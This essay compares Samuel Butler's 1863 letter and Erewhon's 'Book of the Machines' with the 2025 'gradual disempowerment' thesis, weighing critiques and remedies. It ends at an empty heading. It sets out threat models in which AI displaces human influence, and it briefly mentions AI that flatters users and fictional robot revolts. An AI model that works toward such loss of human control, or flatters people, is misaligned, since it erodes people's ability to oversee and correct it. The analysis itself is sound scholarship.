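# Samuel Butler's argument that machines would gradually supplant humans, compared with modern theses of gradual disempowerment

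## Butler's argument, from the 1863 letter to Erewhon

The English writer Samuel Butler (1835–1902) argued in 1863 and again in 1872 that machines would gradually supplant humans. His argument has much in common with "gradual disempowerment", a thesis some AI researchers have advanced since 2025. It holds that people could lose their influence over society through many small handovers to AI, without a sudden takeover.

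Butler took a degree in classics at Cambridge, declined to become a clergyman and emigrated to New Zealand. According to Robinson's *Butler, Samuel* (1990), the entry in the Dictionary of New Zealand Biography, he landed on 27 January 1860, built up a sheep station of some 55,000 acres and left in June 1864, having doubled his capital. In the colony he read Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, which had appeared weeks before he landed. Darwin's theory holds that offspring vary slightly, that more are born than can survive, and that helpful variations therefore spread. Butler defended the theory in a dialogue for the *Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, in December 1862. Darwin saw a copy of the dialogue and praised its accuracy.

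On 13 June 1863 the *Press* published a letter by Butler, headed "Darwin among the Machines" and signed "Cellarius", that applied Darwin's theory to machinery. The letter is reprinted in his posthumous collection *Canterbury Pieces* (1914). Butler rewrote it for a London paper in 1865, then enlarged it again for *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel about a traveller who finds a hidden country beyond the mountains. The people there have outlawed most machinery. Chapters 23 to 25 contain "The Book of the Machines", the treatise that persuaded them to do so.

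### Who is speaking

The letter has one voice, that of Cellarius. In the novel, Butler puts several people between himself and the reader. The traveller who narrates the story translates and abridges the treatise, and admits to making errors and skipping what he could not follow. The treatise's author is a professor of "hypothetics", a subject in which students at the Colleges of Unreason practise answering questions about impossible situations. The narrator describes the professor's case as "his reasoning, or unreasoning" (Project Gutenberg text). The professor in turn reports a speech by people who are content to let the machines rule. A rival writer then answers the treatise.

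The prediction that human bondage will arrive "noiselessly and by imperceptible approaches" comes from the people who accept the outcome, though readers can easily lose track of this. They offer it as comfort, because the change will be too slow to hurt anyone's pride. In chapter 25 (the text of Standard Ebooks' *The Machines*), the professor answers that he has nothing in common with anyone who argues this way.

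In the letter, Cellarius himself predicts that people will probably be better off as the machines' domestic animals than in their present wild state. Nine years later, in *Erewhon*, Butler kept the sentence almost word for word but gave it to opponents whose view the professor rejects.

### The argument in six steps

Butler never numbers his premises, and he scatters them over both texts. In order, they run as follows.

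1. Machines develop far faster than organisms. This is in both texts. Cellarius compares the simple lever with the machinery of the *Great Eastern*, the giant steamship of the day, and the cumbrous clocks of the thirteenth century with the pocket watch. The professor, in NZETC's *The Book of the Machines* (chapter 23), sets the last thousand years of mechanical progress against an assumed twenty million years of conscious life. The comparison lets him meet an obvious objection, that the engines of his time threaten nobody. He agrees. He fears no existing machine, only the speed at which machines are turning into something else.

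2. Usefulness to people selects among machines as nature selects among animals. Cellarius states this in the letter, and a footnote in Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines* supplies an example. The small knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe is the remnant of a broad, flat base that once kept the hot bowl off the table. In chapter 24 the professor adds that the selection bears on people too. Machines cannot struggle against one another, so people do their struggling for them, and a man who fails to promote the good machines and scrap the bad ones is "left behind in the race of competition".

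3. Machines come to regulate themselves, feed themselves and reproduce with human help. In the letter, self-regulation will be to machines what intellect has been to people. Chapter 25 has the details: an engine that supplies itself with oil, and the governor, a device that adjusts the engine's own use of its power. Reproduction looks like the weak point, since no steam engine bears young. The professor replies in chapter 24 that red clover cannot reproduce without the humble-bee, and nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system. People do for machines what the bee does for clover. As *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of ideas about self-reproducing machines, points out, Butler had in mind whole groups of machines that produce other kinds, and he compared a complicated machine to a city or a society.

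4. Population and habits of mind have grown up around machines, so giving them up would be ruinous. This step belongs almost wholly to the novel. Steam has allowed the population to multiply, the professor argues in chapter 25, and to withdraw it suddenly would be like doubling the number of mouths with no more food. In chapter 24 he goes further. Strip people of every tool, and of the knowledge of how to make tools, and they would be extinct in six weeks. Even the human soul, he says there, is "a machine-made thing".

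5. Each step brings comfort, so people acquiesce. Cellarius ends his letter by calling humanity "absolutely acquiescent in our bondage". The fuller psychology comes from the contented party in chapter 25, who expect that most people "will acquiesce in any arrangement which gives them better food and clothing". The professor does not dispute this as a forecast. He complains himself, in chapter 24, that machines have preyed on a human preference for material over spiritual interests, and that the servant glides into the master by "imperceptible approaches".

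6. People end as horses and dogs are now, and the machines treat them kindly because they need them. Cellarius says this in his own voice in the letter, the contented party in the novel. Machines will want people to build them, feed them with fuel, repair them and break up their remains for new machines. Cellarius supports the point with a thought experiment. If every animal in Great Britain died and all foreign trade stopped, the loss of human life would be fearful, and machines without people would fare as badly or worse.

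The sixth step is the weakest. A keeper who needs a herd has much less reason to preserve any particular animal than to preserve the herd as a whole. Butler kept sheep for a living and knew this. In the 1862 dialogue, the speaker who defends Darwin remarks that careful culling improves the flock. Machines that domesticated people on those terms could still decide which of them live, breed and prosper.

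The machines' need for people may not last, either. Cellarius grants that machines depend on people only until their own reproductive organs develop, and he expects people to help develop them because doing so is profitable. The progress described in the third step therefore weakens the protection promised in the sixth. The contented party make the same admission in passing when they say that man has nothing to worry about "so long as he continues to be in any way profitable to the machines". Working horses did later stop being profitable to their owners. Neither speaker says what would happen to people once machines no longer needed them.

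### Two remedies

Cellarius calls for war to the death against machines. He wants every machine destroyed, without exception, and people to return to the primeval condition of the race. If someone objects that this is impossible, he takes that as proof that "our servitude has commenced in good earnest".

This argument is clever but poor, because no answer could count against it. If people can destroy the machines, Cellarius says they should, and if they cannot, he takes this as proof that he was right. He also assumes that whatever people cannot do without has become their master, which is what he needs to show.

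The professor asks for less. He would halt all further mechanical progress and destroy the improvements of the last three hundred years. He would prefer five hundred, but accepts that he must compromise. The fourth step of his own argument rules out destroying every machine, because if machines made human beings what they are, human beings would be destroyed too. He admits that even his moderate proposal means "much present suffering", but he thinks the alternative is worse.

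Butler then describes the remedy in practice. After several years of wrangling over whether to spare a mangle, a laundry press popular with washerwomen, the Erewhonians agreed to destroy all machines invented in the previous 271 years, a cutoff that just included the mangle. The law now treats inventors like people with typhus, who are criminals because Erewhon punishes illness as a crime. A civil war between machinists and anti-machinists followed and is said to have halved the population. During the fighting, the anti-machinists used every known improvement in weaponry and invented some new ones, on the advice of the Professors of Inconsistency and Evasion.

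The joke about the weapons is also the best evidence in the book for the second step. Even a party that exists to abolish machines has to fight with the latest ones, because its enemies will have them. But the party's victory is evidence against any reading in which the process is unstoppable. The Erewhonians stopped it, though half of them died. Some three centuries later (the narrator's dates are loose), the antiquarians who reassembled the old machines for museums had no wish to use them.

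### From dependence to subjection

The step from the fourth premise to the conclusion needs more support than Butler usually gives it. People depend on something if they cannot give it up without great loss. They are subject to another party or system if its needs settle their conduct and prospects. The professor says that the air people breathe is hardly more necessary to their bodies than machines are to their civilisation, but nobody is a servant of the air. Similarly, a city would starve within weeks if farming stopped, but that does not make the city subject to its wheat. The size of the loss does not by itself show who is adjusting to whom.

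Besides human dependence on machines, Cellarius cites the growing number of people who spend their working lives tending them. The objection is that these workers serve an employer, who could in principle shut the factory tomorrow.

Butler's best reply comes in chapter 25, where he compares an engine driver with his locomotive. The driver seems free and the locomotive does not, because he can stop it whenever he pleases. The professor partly agrees, but says the driver can only please to stop at places other people have fixed for him, or when an obstruction forces him to. He obeys his masters because they give him food and warmth, and he will stop driving if they withhold these, just as the engine stops without coal and water. His employers know roughly how much of each it takes to keep him at work, and drivers hardly ever stop a train on a whim. Butler had ridden on the footplate himself,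 on the first train from Christchurch to Ferrymead in December 1863, according to Robinson.

This is much better than the comparison with air because it describes a person who organizes his conduct around the running of a system and must keep doing so to earn his living. It still has two problems.

The first is that the professor is really arguing for determinism, the view that earlier causes fix everything a person does. He wants to show that an engine's regularity doesn't prove it lacks life, since human conduct is just as regular underneath. If so, his argument applies equally to a hermit who grows his own food, and it no longer distinguishes a ruled life from an unruled one. The useful part of the example is just the timetable, the wages and the orders.

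The second is that the driver's masters are people. He is subject to a railway company, but it does not follow that anybody is subject to the railway itself. The professor sees this, and asks whether there is no spontaneity in "those who drive the driver". Butler then has the narrator interrupt to say that he has left out an obscure argument on the subject, although it is the most important thing in the chapter.

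The second step can fill the gap. Suppose the directors of a railway want to run fewer trains, or to keep old engines because the drivers prefer them. If a rival line buys better engines, it takes their traffic, and they must change course or lose the company. Their choices are then fixed in much the way the driver's are, with profit in place of food and warmth. This doesn't require the engines to want anything, but it does require strong competition under rules that nobody can change. Governments sometimes do change the rules, as the Erewhonians did.

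The driver also has bargaining power. The train can't run without him, so his masters have to feed him. His position is tolerable for the same reason that the contented party expect domesticated humans to be comfortable, and it carries the same risk.

### Machines as limbs

Butler himself made the strongest objection to this argument in "Lucubratio Ebria", roughly "a drunken night's study". He wrote it after returning to England, and the *Press* printed it on 29 July 1865.

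The article corrects "a previous correspondent of this paper", meaning Cellarius, for treating machines as creatures with identities of their own and expecting them to triumph. Butler now argues that machines are limbs that people keep outside their bodies, and he calls man a "machinate mammal". An early ape that picked up a stick had lengthened its arm. An umbrella is an organ for wet weather, a pocket-book holds part of its owner's memory, and a railway train is a foot that five hundred people may own at once. On this view, machines are parts of people, not a separate group that could come to rule them.

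*Erewhon* repeats the same case as the only serious attempt to answer the professor. The rival writer's one worry is that machines will equalize people's powers, so that the weak survive and pass on their weakness until the human body becomes rudimentary. *Babbage Meets Darwin* attributes this warning to Butler without mentioning that it comes from the machines' defender.

The limb view does rule out the idea that machines form a rival race, but I doubt that it rules out subjection, because the article's own list of limbs includes a person. A fully developed specimen of humanity, Butler writes, has "a large box upon wheels, two horses, and a coachman". If a rich man's limbs include the people who work for him, then the engine driver is a limb of the railway's owners. He has no more say over the train than before, but his masters are now the owners rather than the machine. Butler more or less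 concedes this when he claims that the real varieties of the human species are now the rich and the poor, and proposes to rate people by the horse-power they can afford to set in motion.

It also does not refute the fourth step. On this account, the plough, the ship and the printing press have made people what they are. Machines are quite unlike natural limbs, because they change their owner and he must keep buying them to keep up with his neighbours.

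### How seriously Butler meant it

Several reviewers of *Erewhon* took the machine chapters for an attempt to make Darwin look ridiculous. Butler denied this in the preface to the second edition, writing that "Nothing could be further from my intention". He professed the deepest admiration for Darwin and hinted that his real target was another book, which he declined to name, and its "specious misuse of analogy".

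Butler was more open in private, telling Darwin in a letter (*From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*, Darwin Correspondence Project) that the book was "Butler's analogy". He meant Joseph Butler's *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), which argues for religion by comparing it with the course of nature. He also called the theory that machines will supplant the human race "obviously absurd". He said he had first worked it up "for mere fun" and put it in the novel to show how a little ingenuity can make an absurd proposition plausible. Later he assured Darwin that the new preface had made his position clear about "having intended no villainy by the machines".

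Butler may have been playing down his book, since he was writing to a man he admired and feared he had offended. He had also returned to the idea in 1865 and again for the novel, which suggests it was more than a joke. Commentators still disagree about whether he meant to support Darwin or to criticise him. But his later testimony supports what he said in the letter. In the preface of 1901, he traces the theory in *Life and Habit*, which he believed "to be quite sound", to the article that treated machines as limbs. He does not endorse Cellarius's argument in this way. My best guess is that Butler never expected machines to rule anybody and thought the limb view was closer to the truth.

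If so, the parts of the argument most open to challenge are the analogies he was parodying: the machine as a species, the clover and the bee, and the human as a well-kept dog. The claims about competition, population and comfort are different because they concern what people do. Someone who thinks a steam engine is no more alive than an egg-cup can still ask whether a railway company that refuses better engines will survive, and what would happen if a country that had fed its growing population by steam tried to give steam up.

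## The modern argument that people could lose influence without an AI revolt

The modern argument is about competition among firms and states, so the machines need not be alive, hostile or ambitious. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) trace the loss of human influence to AI taking over most of the work in the economy, culture and the state. Each system may do roughly what its owner asks, whereas other accounts of catastrophic AI risk usually involve systems that deceive their makers. A shorter version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025. By October 2026, CBS News had covered the thesis in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*.

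### The six claims

In AI research, "alignment" usually means getting an AI system to do what people want. Kulveit and colleagues apply the word to whole societies. An economy, culture or state is aligned to the degree that it produces what people want. They make six claims:

1. Large societal systems are at present roughly aligned with human interests, though nothing guarantees that they will stay so.
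2. Two things keep them aligned: what people do on purpose, such as voting or choosing what to buy, and the systems' reliance on human labour and thought.
3. As AI replaces that labour and thought, both of these weaken, and the systems drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that harm people, AI may chase those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems influence one another, so misalignment in one can spread to the rest.
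6. The result could be a permanent loss of human influence and, in the extreme case, extinction.

Wars and pollution are obvious objections to the first claim. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, answers that populations have still grown, become richer and lived longer.

The sixth claim is much harder to defend because of the word "permanent". Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that delegation alone does not establish permanence. People who have handed over a great many decisions may still hold the right to decide, have a substitute for the AI, and keep institutions that can revise the arrangement. A government that lets AI run its tax office still controls the office if it can dismiss the AI and collect taxes another way. Anyone defending the claim therefore has to explain why people would lose these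 ways of reversing the delegation.

### Explicit and implicit alignment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that societal systems have stayed aligned with human interests only because they needed human participation. Explicit alignment is the influence people exert on purpose, such as by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Implicit alignment arises because an economy, culture or state cannot run without people's work and thought, so it has to keep them fed, schooled and reasonably cooperative.

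Most explicit influence depends on the need for human labor. A strike succeeds because production stops without the workers. Shoppers influence firms with money that most of them earned by working. A government that ignores an election risks unpaid taxes, staff who stop coming to work and soldiers who refuse to fire. If AI did the work, people could still strike, shop and vote, but they would have much less leverage.

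This is why legal rights alone do not guarantee that people keep their influence. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal proposal for corporations run by AI, offers a common reassurance about disempowerment: "Humans will retain the power to vote, elect representatives, and regulate AI." They may well keep all three as legal rights, but that does not establish that a government would still have to respect the result.

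The word "only" in the paper's claim is probably too strong. Pensioners do little paid work, yet democracies look after them fairly well, partly because of law, habit and affection. But pensioners live among workers who are fond of them and expect to grow old themselves, so their case doesn't show how a state would treat its citizens if hardly any of them were useful to it.

### The economy, step by step

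The process begins with AI systems that work well. In one of 80,000 Hours' illustrations, a financial firm adopts AI trading systems that outperform human traders, and its competitors copy it. Nobody has lost power yet, and the early adopters have gained some. Later, a corporate board tries to change direction against its AI's advice, and the share price falls because the AI had the better strategy. The directors can still overrule the AI, but they learn not to. Firms that insist on human judgement lose business to competitors that rely on AI.

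Human skills then decline. Training an accountant takes years, and an employer who expects AI to do the job before the training pays off has little reason to start. Students can decide against training for the same reason. Investment in people may therefore fall before AI can match them, and the resulting shortage of skilled people makes AI more attractive. This is one way a firm can lose the option of returning to human workers, because it may be free to stop using AI but have nobody to hire instead.

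As firms buy less labour, a larger share of their income goes to the owners of AI systems, data centres and other capital. People who lived on wages lose their bargaining power as workers and, soon afterwards, much of their influence as customers.

One of the two outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues distinguish is relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off or grow richer while their share of influence shrinks. Suppose people direct all spending at the start, and their spending then doubles while the economy grows twentyfold. The usual economic statistics would show a boom, but people would account for only a tenth of demand.

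In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure basic needs or freedoms. Rising prices could lead to this. If businesses that serve no human customer compete with people for land, water and energy, and the cost of food and housing triples, the people in the example are worse off than when they began. Whether this happens depends on who directs the other nine-tenths of spending, since firms currently have human owners.

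### Culture and the state

People have so far made nearly all culture and passed it on, which limits how harmful it can become. A group whose beliefs led its members to starve or stop working tended to lose out to other groups, and its beliefs tended to die out too. That limit weakens once an economy can run without people. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong that drew replies from several of the paper's authors, accepts this point but rejects much of the rest. AI may also change what people like. Media companies could use it to make more addictive entertainment, and the same techniques would work for political persuasion.

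States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI replaces the officials and soldiers, and its profits supply the revenue, a government has less reason to care what citizens think, as critics already say of some oil-funded governments. It also has less to fear from them, because automated police and armies would not side with protesters. This would not require a coup, since politicians could still make the decisions while AI systems advise them on which laws to pass, draft the laws and carry them out.

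### Why redistribution may not be enough

The obvious remedy for lost wages is to tax AI and give the money to citizens. This would restore their incomes and might work well for a long time. But citizens who once earned a living from many employers would now depend on the state alone, which would no longer need their taxes. The state would have to keep supporting them even as it lost one of its main reasons to do so. Meanwhile, companies that profit from AI would be spending part of their growing wealth on influencing policy and public opinion.

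David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, told 80,000 Hours in an interview that if a basic income from the government is all people have, the way to get ahead is to persuade the government to give their own group more. He expected many citizens to become "full-time activists" who would have to compete with other possible uses of the money.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that the state could tax AI, give everybody a stake in the market and let them draw only the returns, so that incomes would continue without a new decision each year. Kulveit answered that this still depends on the state, which has to enforce property rights. The critic replied that property rights already depend on the state today. Another participant, answering on Kulveit's behalf, said that a worker who loses his savings can keep earning, while a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. That seems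 right, and it applies to a stake in the market as much as to a monthly payment.

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes a tax on AI use and urges governments to pass it before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. Acting early would be easier, but a later government could still repeal the tax or keep the proceeds.

The critic noticed a gap in the argument about mutual reinforcement. If the economy, culture and the state strengthen one another's tendencies, and all three start out fairly well aligned, they might keep one another aligned. Voters can restrain companies, and prosperous citizens can support a free press. One author replied that the feedback "can easily go the opposite way", which is a much weaker claim than that it will. The direction depends on which changes first and how fast, and the paper has no model that would settle this.

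### The paper's remedies

Kulveit and colleagues sort their proposals into four groups. The first is to measure how much influence people and AI each have over economies, culture and politics, and to decide in advance what would count as a warning. The second is to limit AI's influence through measures such as mandatory human oversight, progressive taxes on revenue from AI, and cultural norms that favour human agency. The third is to increase people's influence through better democratic processes, AI systems that people can understand, and AI delegates that represent a person's interests and can compete with other AI. The fourth is to research what they call ecosystem alignment, or how to keep a whole society of interacting people and machines in line with human values.

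"Gradual Disempowerment" acknowledges that limits on AI influence are mostly stopgaps. A firm or country that observes them puts itself at a disadvantage, which grows as AI improves. The remaining proposals are more ambitious but vaguer, and research on ecosystem alignment has barely begun.

In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) simulated the effect of some standard safeguards, including formal procedures for contesting AI decisions. The safeguards delayed the point of no return from 15–20 years to 25–35 years but did not prevent it. No government has yet operated under the simulated conditions, so these figures depend on the simulation's assumptions and shouldn't be taken as a forecast.

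### Earlier versions

Several people had described parts of this before 2025. Paul Christiano, in *What failure looks like* (2019), imagined AI getting better at pursuing goals that people can measure, at the expense of what they care about, until human reasoning could no longer steer society. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell (2023) described a "production web" of automated companies that trade with one another, become too complex for anyone to oversee and use up resources people need. Dan Hendrycks (2023) argued that competition works on AI systems as natural selection works on animals, favouring selfish systems.

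Atoosa Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis (2024) holds that manipulation, surveillance, insecurity and economic disruption wear down a society's resilience until it collapses under a shock it would once have survived. Kulveit and colleagues put more weight on what happens when institutions stop needing people, which could occur without a collapse.

### Would people resist?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Jedlička argues that gradual scenarios leave out most of what societies do when a technology threatens them. Jedlička also says these scenarios assume uninterrupted technical progress. One of the criticised models explicitly assumes "no external disruptions". Kulveit and colleagues don't state such an assumption, but Jedlička finds a similar one in their phrase "the natural evolution of current trends and incentives". In their account, the feedback loops all lead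 towards disempowerment and the public is mostly passive.

Jedlička expects conflict instead. People whose livelihoods depend on AI may form one political bloc, and people who have lost work or autonomy may form another. Displaced professionals should be better at organising than displaced weavers were, and Hollywood's writers have already gone on strike over AI. Countries will also differ, since the European Union regulates more heavily than the United States and China's government keeps tight control of deployment. The expectation of very powerful AI may provoke a reaction, the "social singularity" of the title, that is strong enough to change how the technology develops before it arrives.

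The criticism is fair about the smoothness of the process. Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice the process and stop it, and they answer that pressure in each system spills over into the others. That explains why resistance would be difficult, but not why there would be so little of it.

This objection does less to undermine the mechanism. The writers had leverage because studios needed scripts and had few other ways of getting them. If a studio can do without writers, a strike gives them no leverage. On this view, resistance is most effective early, when AI has done the least harm and the fewest people see a reason to resist. National differences help only if a country that restrains AI can compete with one that doesn't. Jedlička concedes that some paths may still end in disempowerment, and that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupts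 them.

### Owners, rulers and their advisers

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* asks who directs the other nine-tenths of spending. It argues that wages may disappear, but people own the capital and could have AI invest it for them. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to human owners. If they do, competition among easily copied systems should push wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax whatever is left. Only a small fraction of people own much capital, so the result would be an extreme concentration of power rather than the disempowerment of everyone.

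Kulveit answered that picking investments is hard when the economy is changing radically. Owning something also doesn't guarantee control of it. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the name of His Majesty, who has almost no say in how the government spends it. In an interview summarised by Wiblin, Duvenaud makes the related point that the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution.

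The king is a weak example of gradual disempowerment. As a commenter pointed out, Charles I was executed and James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave up power with those examples in mind, which is closer to a violent takeover. The aristocrats are a better example, but they lost influence to other people. Neither case shows how all human owners could lose out at once, so the critic is more convincing on this point. However, the objection gives no reassurance to the majority of people, who own little.

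The critic doubts that the few people at the top could lose power as well. Only a few companies and countries lead, their leaders deal with one another repeatedly, and they would have strong reasons to cooperate before they lost everything. They would also have truthful AI advisers to warn them of what was coming and help them negotiate and keep agreements. The critic guesses that universal disempowerment, with the technical problem of aligning AI solved, is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

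Much of this disagreement comes from the word "aligned". Kulveit means AI that "does what the developer wants and approves" and resolves conflicts tolerably well. An AI adviser of this kind in a government ministry has to be loyal to someone. If it serves the institution, officials may gradually come to simply approve its recommendations, because the institution's interests are not the same as theirs. If it serves the president personally, a republic is moving toward dictatorship. The critic asks why officials in the first case wouldn't foresee this loss of influence and change the AI's goals. They might, if they could still govern without it and a rival state wouldn't benefit from the interruption.

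Good advice also doesn't help people who ignore it. One of the paper's authors observed that political leaders already regularly appoint and listen to bad advisers when better ones are available. Another thought that some leaders would knowingly accept a deal that kept them rich and powerful for a century before their AI took over. Even when all sides want to cooperate, they may fail to agree on how to divide the gains.

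The critic also tries to strengthen the thesis by adding a commercial reason. Customers may prefer AI that flatters them and plays down distant risks, so companies may stop offering truthful AI, and eventually their own managers may have no access to it. The critic finds this coherent but not very likely, because AI must be truthful wherever people can check its answers, and that truthfulness may carry over to answers they can't check.

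Because the process is slow, people have time to respond, and the critic would leave most of the work until the problem is easier to see. Waiting makes sense if people's ability to act stays roughly constant, but according to the thesis it will shrink as skills, wages and bargaining power decline together. Warnings may also be weak. The critic grants that AI advisers would be more likely to raise the alarm about a future in which everyone dies than about one that is merely much worse than it could have been.

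## Where the two arguments match and where they part

Butler and the modern authors both describe a society that gives up control through many small, sensible decisions. They share five premises.

| Premise | Butler | Kulveit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody needs malice or a plan | People and machines never want things so different that they fight | AI systems can do as they are told and never coordinate a bid for power |
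| Each step benefits whoever takes it | People improve machines because they think it serves their interest | Firms and officials adopt AI because it works better or costs less |
| Those who abstain lose | A man who neglects good machines falls behind his competitors | Decision-makers who resist lose their places to those who don't |
| Reversal grows dearer | A population that grew on steam would starve without it | Skills and bargaining power decline, so people find it harder to go back |
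| People consent | Most people accept whatever feeds and clothes them more cheaply | People welcome better goods, services and advice, at least at first |

The two arguments match least closely on consent. Butler's contented party like the arrangement, whereas David Duvenaud, in his interview with Wiblin, expects many voters to object. He predicts that politicians will promise to keep humans in charge, but that competition will leave them no workable way to slow automation, and voters will be frustrated every time. In his account, disempowerment can therefore continue without consent if its opponents lack the means to stop it. In Erewhon, people stopped the process once the professor had persuaded enough of them.

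The two arguments also differ on what makes reversal difficult. Butler's professor worries that people would go hungry, a hardship that a determined country could choose to endure, and the Erewhonians endured a civil war as well. In the modern account, reversal requires greater sacrifice over time, while the people who would have to order it lose influence.

### Whether the machines go on needing people

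The two arguments differ mainly over the contented party's condition that people stay "in any way profitable to the machines". The party expects this condition to hold because machines will need people to tend them, breed them and compete on their behalf. In chapter 25 of the Standard Ebooks text, the machines will "war eternally" among themselves, with man as "the being through whose agency the struggle will be principally conducted".

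Under the modern thesis, humans are also protected while they are needed, but that need will end. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," Duvenaud told Wiblin, adding that this is the key thing that will change. If AI can mine the fuel, repair the engines and plan a company's strategy, it can do every job the contented party listed, including the fighting.

Duvenaud's remark is too reassuring about the past. An owner who needs slaves has a reason to keep them alive and fit for work, but no reason to free them. Butler's contented party are untroubled by this, saying that slaves are "tolerably happy if they have good masters". Duvenaud's fuller argument is that countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power built richer economies and better armies, and that people with jobs to get to must be able to move around without asking permission. On this account, people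 gained their freedom because states needed their skill and initiative. If AI replaces skilled thinking before it replaces manual work, people could for a time be useful but unfree, as Butler described.

Butler could have reached the modern conclusion, since his 1863 letter foresaw machines that reproduce without people. Taylor and Dorin (2018), in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, a history of early ideas about evolving machines, read his promise that machines would take good care of people as lasting only while machines rely on them for maintenance and reproduction. Butler himself never says what would happen once that reliance ended.

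Later writers did. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), robots rise against their makers and surround the factory that produces them. The people inside realise that their only bargaining chip is the formula without which the robots will die out. Taylor and Dorin also describe S. Fowler Wright's story *Automata* (1929), in which machines design their own offspring, stop needing people to service them, and take over.

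### A worked example

The same rule can produce both outcomes. Suppose a worker costs 20,000 a year to keep and produces goods worth 50,000. His employer gains 30,000 and so, like the owner of Butler's horse, has good reason to feed him, house him and send for a doctor when he is ill.

Then a machine that does the same work for 10,000 a year comes on the market, and employers can buy as many as they like. Nobody will now pay more than 10,000 a year for the work, whether a person or a machine does it. The worker is as skilled and diligent as before, but he costs 10,000 a year more to keep than his work is worth.

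In both cases the employer keeps a worker if the work is worth more than the upkeep. If *v* is the value of the goods, *c* the cost of the machine and *u* the worker's upkeep, the employer keeps the worker when the smaller of *v* and *c* is greater than *u*. Before the machine existed, only *v* mattered, and the employer kept the worker because *v* was 50,000 and *u* was 20,000. Afterwards the smaller number is *c*, at 10,000, which is less than the upkeep, so the employer no longer keeps the worker.

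The same rule applies if the machine gets cheaper gradually. When it costs 40,000, the worker can still ask for any wage up to that amount. At 25,000, he has only 5,000 above his upkeep to bargain over, but employing him still makes commercial sense. Below 20,000, it no longer makes sense to employ him. A steady fall in machine prices could therefore squeeze wages for years before employers lost their commercial reason to keep workers. Until then, anyone who checked only whether employers still fed their workers would notice very little.

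The example omits a great deal. If machines are scarce, their owners will use them for the most valuable work and may leave the rest to people at a living wage. A worker who owns land or shares can pay for his own upkeep. Voters can tax whoever gains from the machine; goods worth 50,000 now cost 10,000 to make, and the difference would keep the worker twice over. Families feed children and grandparents whether or not they produce anything. But the worker's labour used to cover his upkeep, and now he depends on other people to respect his property or his vote, or to care about him.

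### Horses, cattle and Labradors

The two accounts are more alike in the early stages. Duvenaud told Wiblin that in the short run the change "probably looks really good for the average human". Goods and services become cheap, people enjoy their luxury apartments, and for a long time there may be little pressure to disempower them further. Living through this relative disempowerment might feel much like the domestication that Butler's contented party looks forward to.

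The comfort has a different source, however, because Butler's machines look after people out of need, whereas people in Duvenaud's machine economy are tolerated because they are cheap to keep. He expects trouble once growth has made land or power scarce again. Ten or a hundred people might live on an acre that could run millions of artificial minds, and others might come to see them as "criminally decadent". In the worked example, the cost of upkeep rises with nothing to cover it. Duvenaud calls this one of the fuzzier parts of his story and concedes that people might go on collecting a small share of the economy's income forever.

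Kulveit and colleagues use an image of farmed cattle that could almost have come from *Erewhon*. It suits Butler's argument better than theirs, because farmers feed cattle to sell the milk and meat, while on the modern thesis people will not be profitable to keep. But the image does undermine the optimism of the contented party, which promises that the machines "will not eat us" and also maintains that the human use of meat has made domestic animals happier.

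*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reports that Elon Musk repeated his long-held view that people will become "like pet Labradors" once AI far surpasses them. A pet is more fortunate than an animal that has to be useful, but it needs an owner who is fond of it. Neither Butler's argument nor the modern thesis relies on machines being fond of people.

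### A rival race or a set of incentives

Butler's machines are a rival race, whereas the modern thesis requires only that firms and states follow their incentives. Kulveit and colleagues therefore don't have to show that a machine can have interests, which is the hardest part of Butler's case. Their thesis also has no master who could decide to be kind, as the contented party hope, and a market can't make that decision.

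The modern account also describes three interacting systems in place of Butler's single line of descent. The anti-machinists in *Erewhon* could use politics, and then an army, against the machines. In the modern account, people would lose that political defence along with their wages.

The timescales differ greatly. The contented party say the revolution will hardly come "in ten thousand years, or ten times that", and ask whether it is wise to worry about something so remote. Duvenaud puts the chance of losing much of what humanity values by 2100 at 70–80%. That figure covers more than gradual disempowerment. He thinks the most likely future begins with gradual disempowerment and ends in a failure to align AI or a faster takeover.

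If the change happens faster, people have less time to repair institutions, but they are also less likely to accept it. The contented party count on "the power of custom" because nobody would feel a change spread over hundreds of generations. If it took thirty years, many people would remember having had more influence, and some of them would want it back.

The professor's fear also differs from those in the modern theses. He objects mainly to the dishonour of being superseded, which horrifies him as much as learning that his remotest ancestors were not human would. Butler, who admired Darwin, gave him an argument that Darwin's readers had good reason to distrust, because people who could accept non-human ancestors and keep their self-respect might also learn to accept non-human successors.

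The modern objection is that people who have lost control can't correct mistakes, including any that lead to their extinction. This objection doesn't depend on pride, since someone content to rank below a machine could still share it.

The remedies differ accordingly. The professor wants to destroy machines, while the modern proposals are to reform the institutions that reward people for handing control to machines. Erewhon could also destroy its machines more easily than a modern country could, because it lay hidden behind mountains and seems to have had no foreign competitor ready to take advantage.

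### The case for letting it happen

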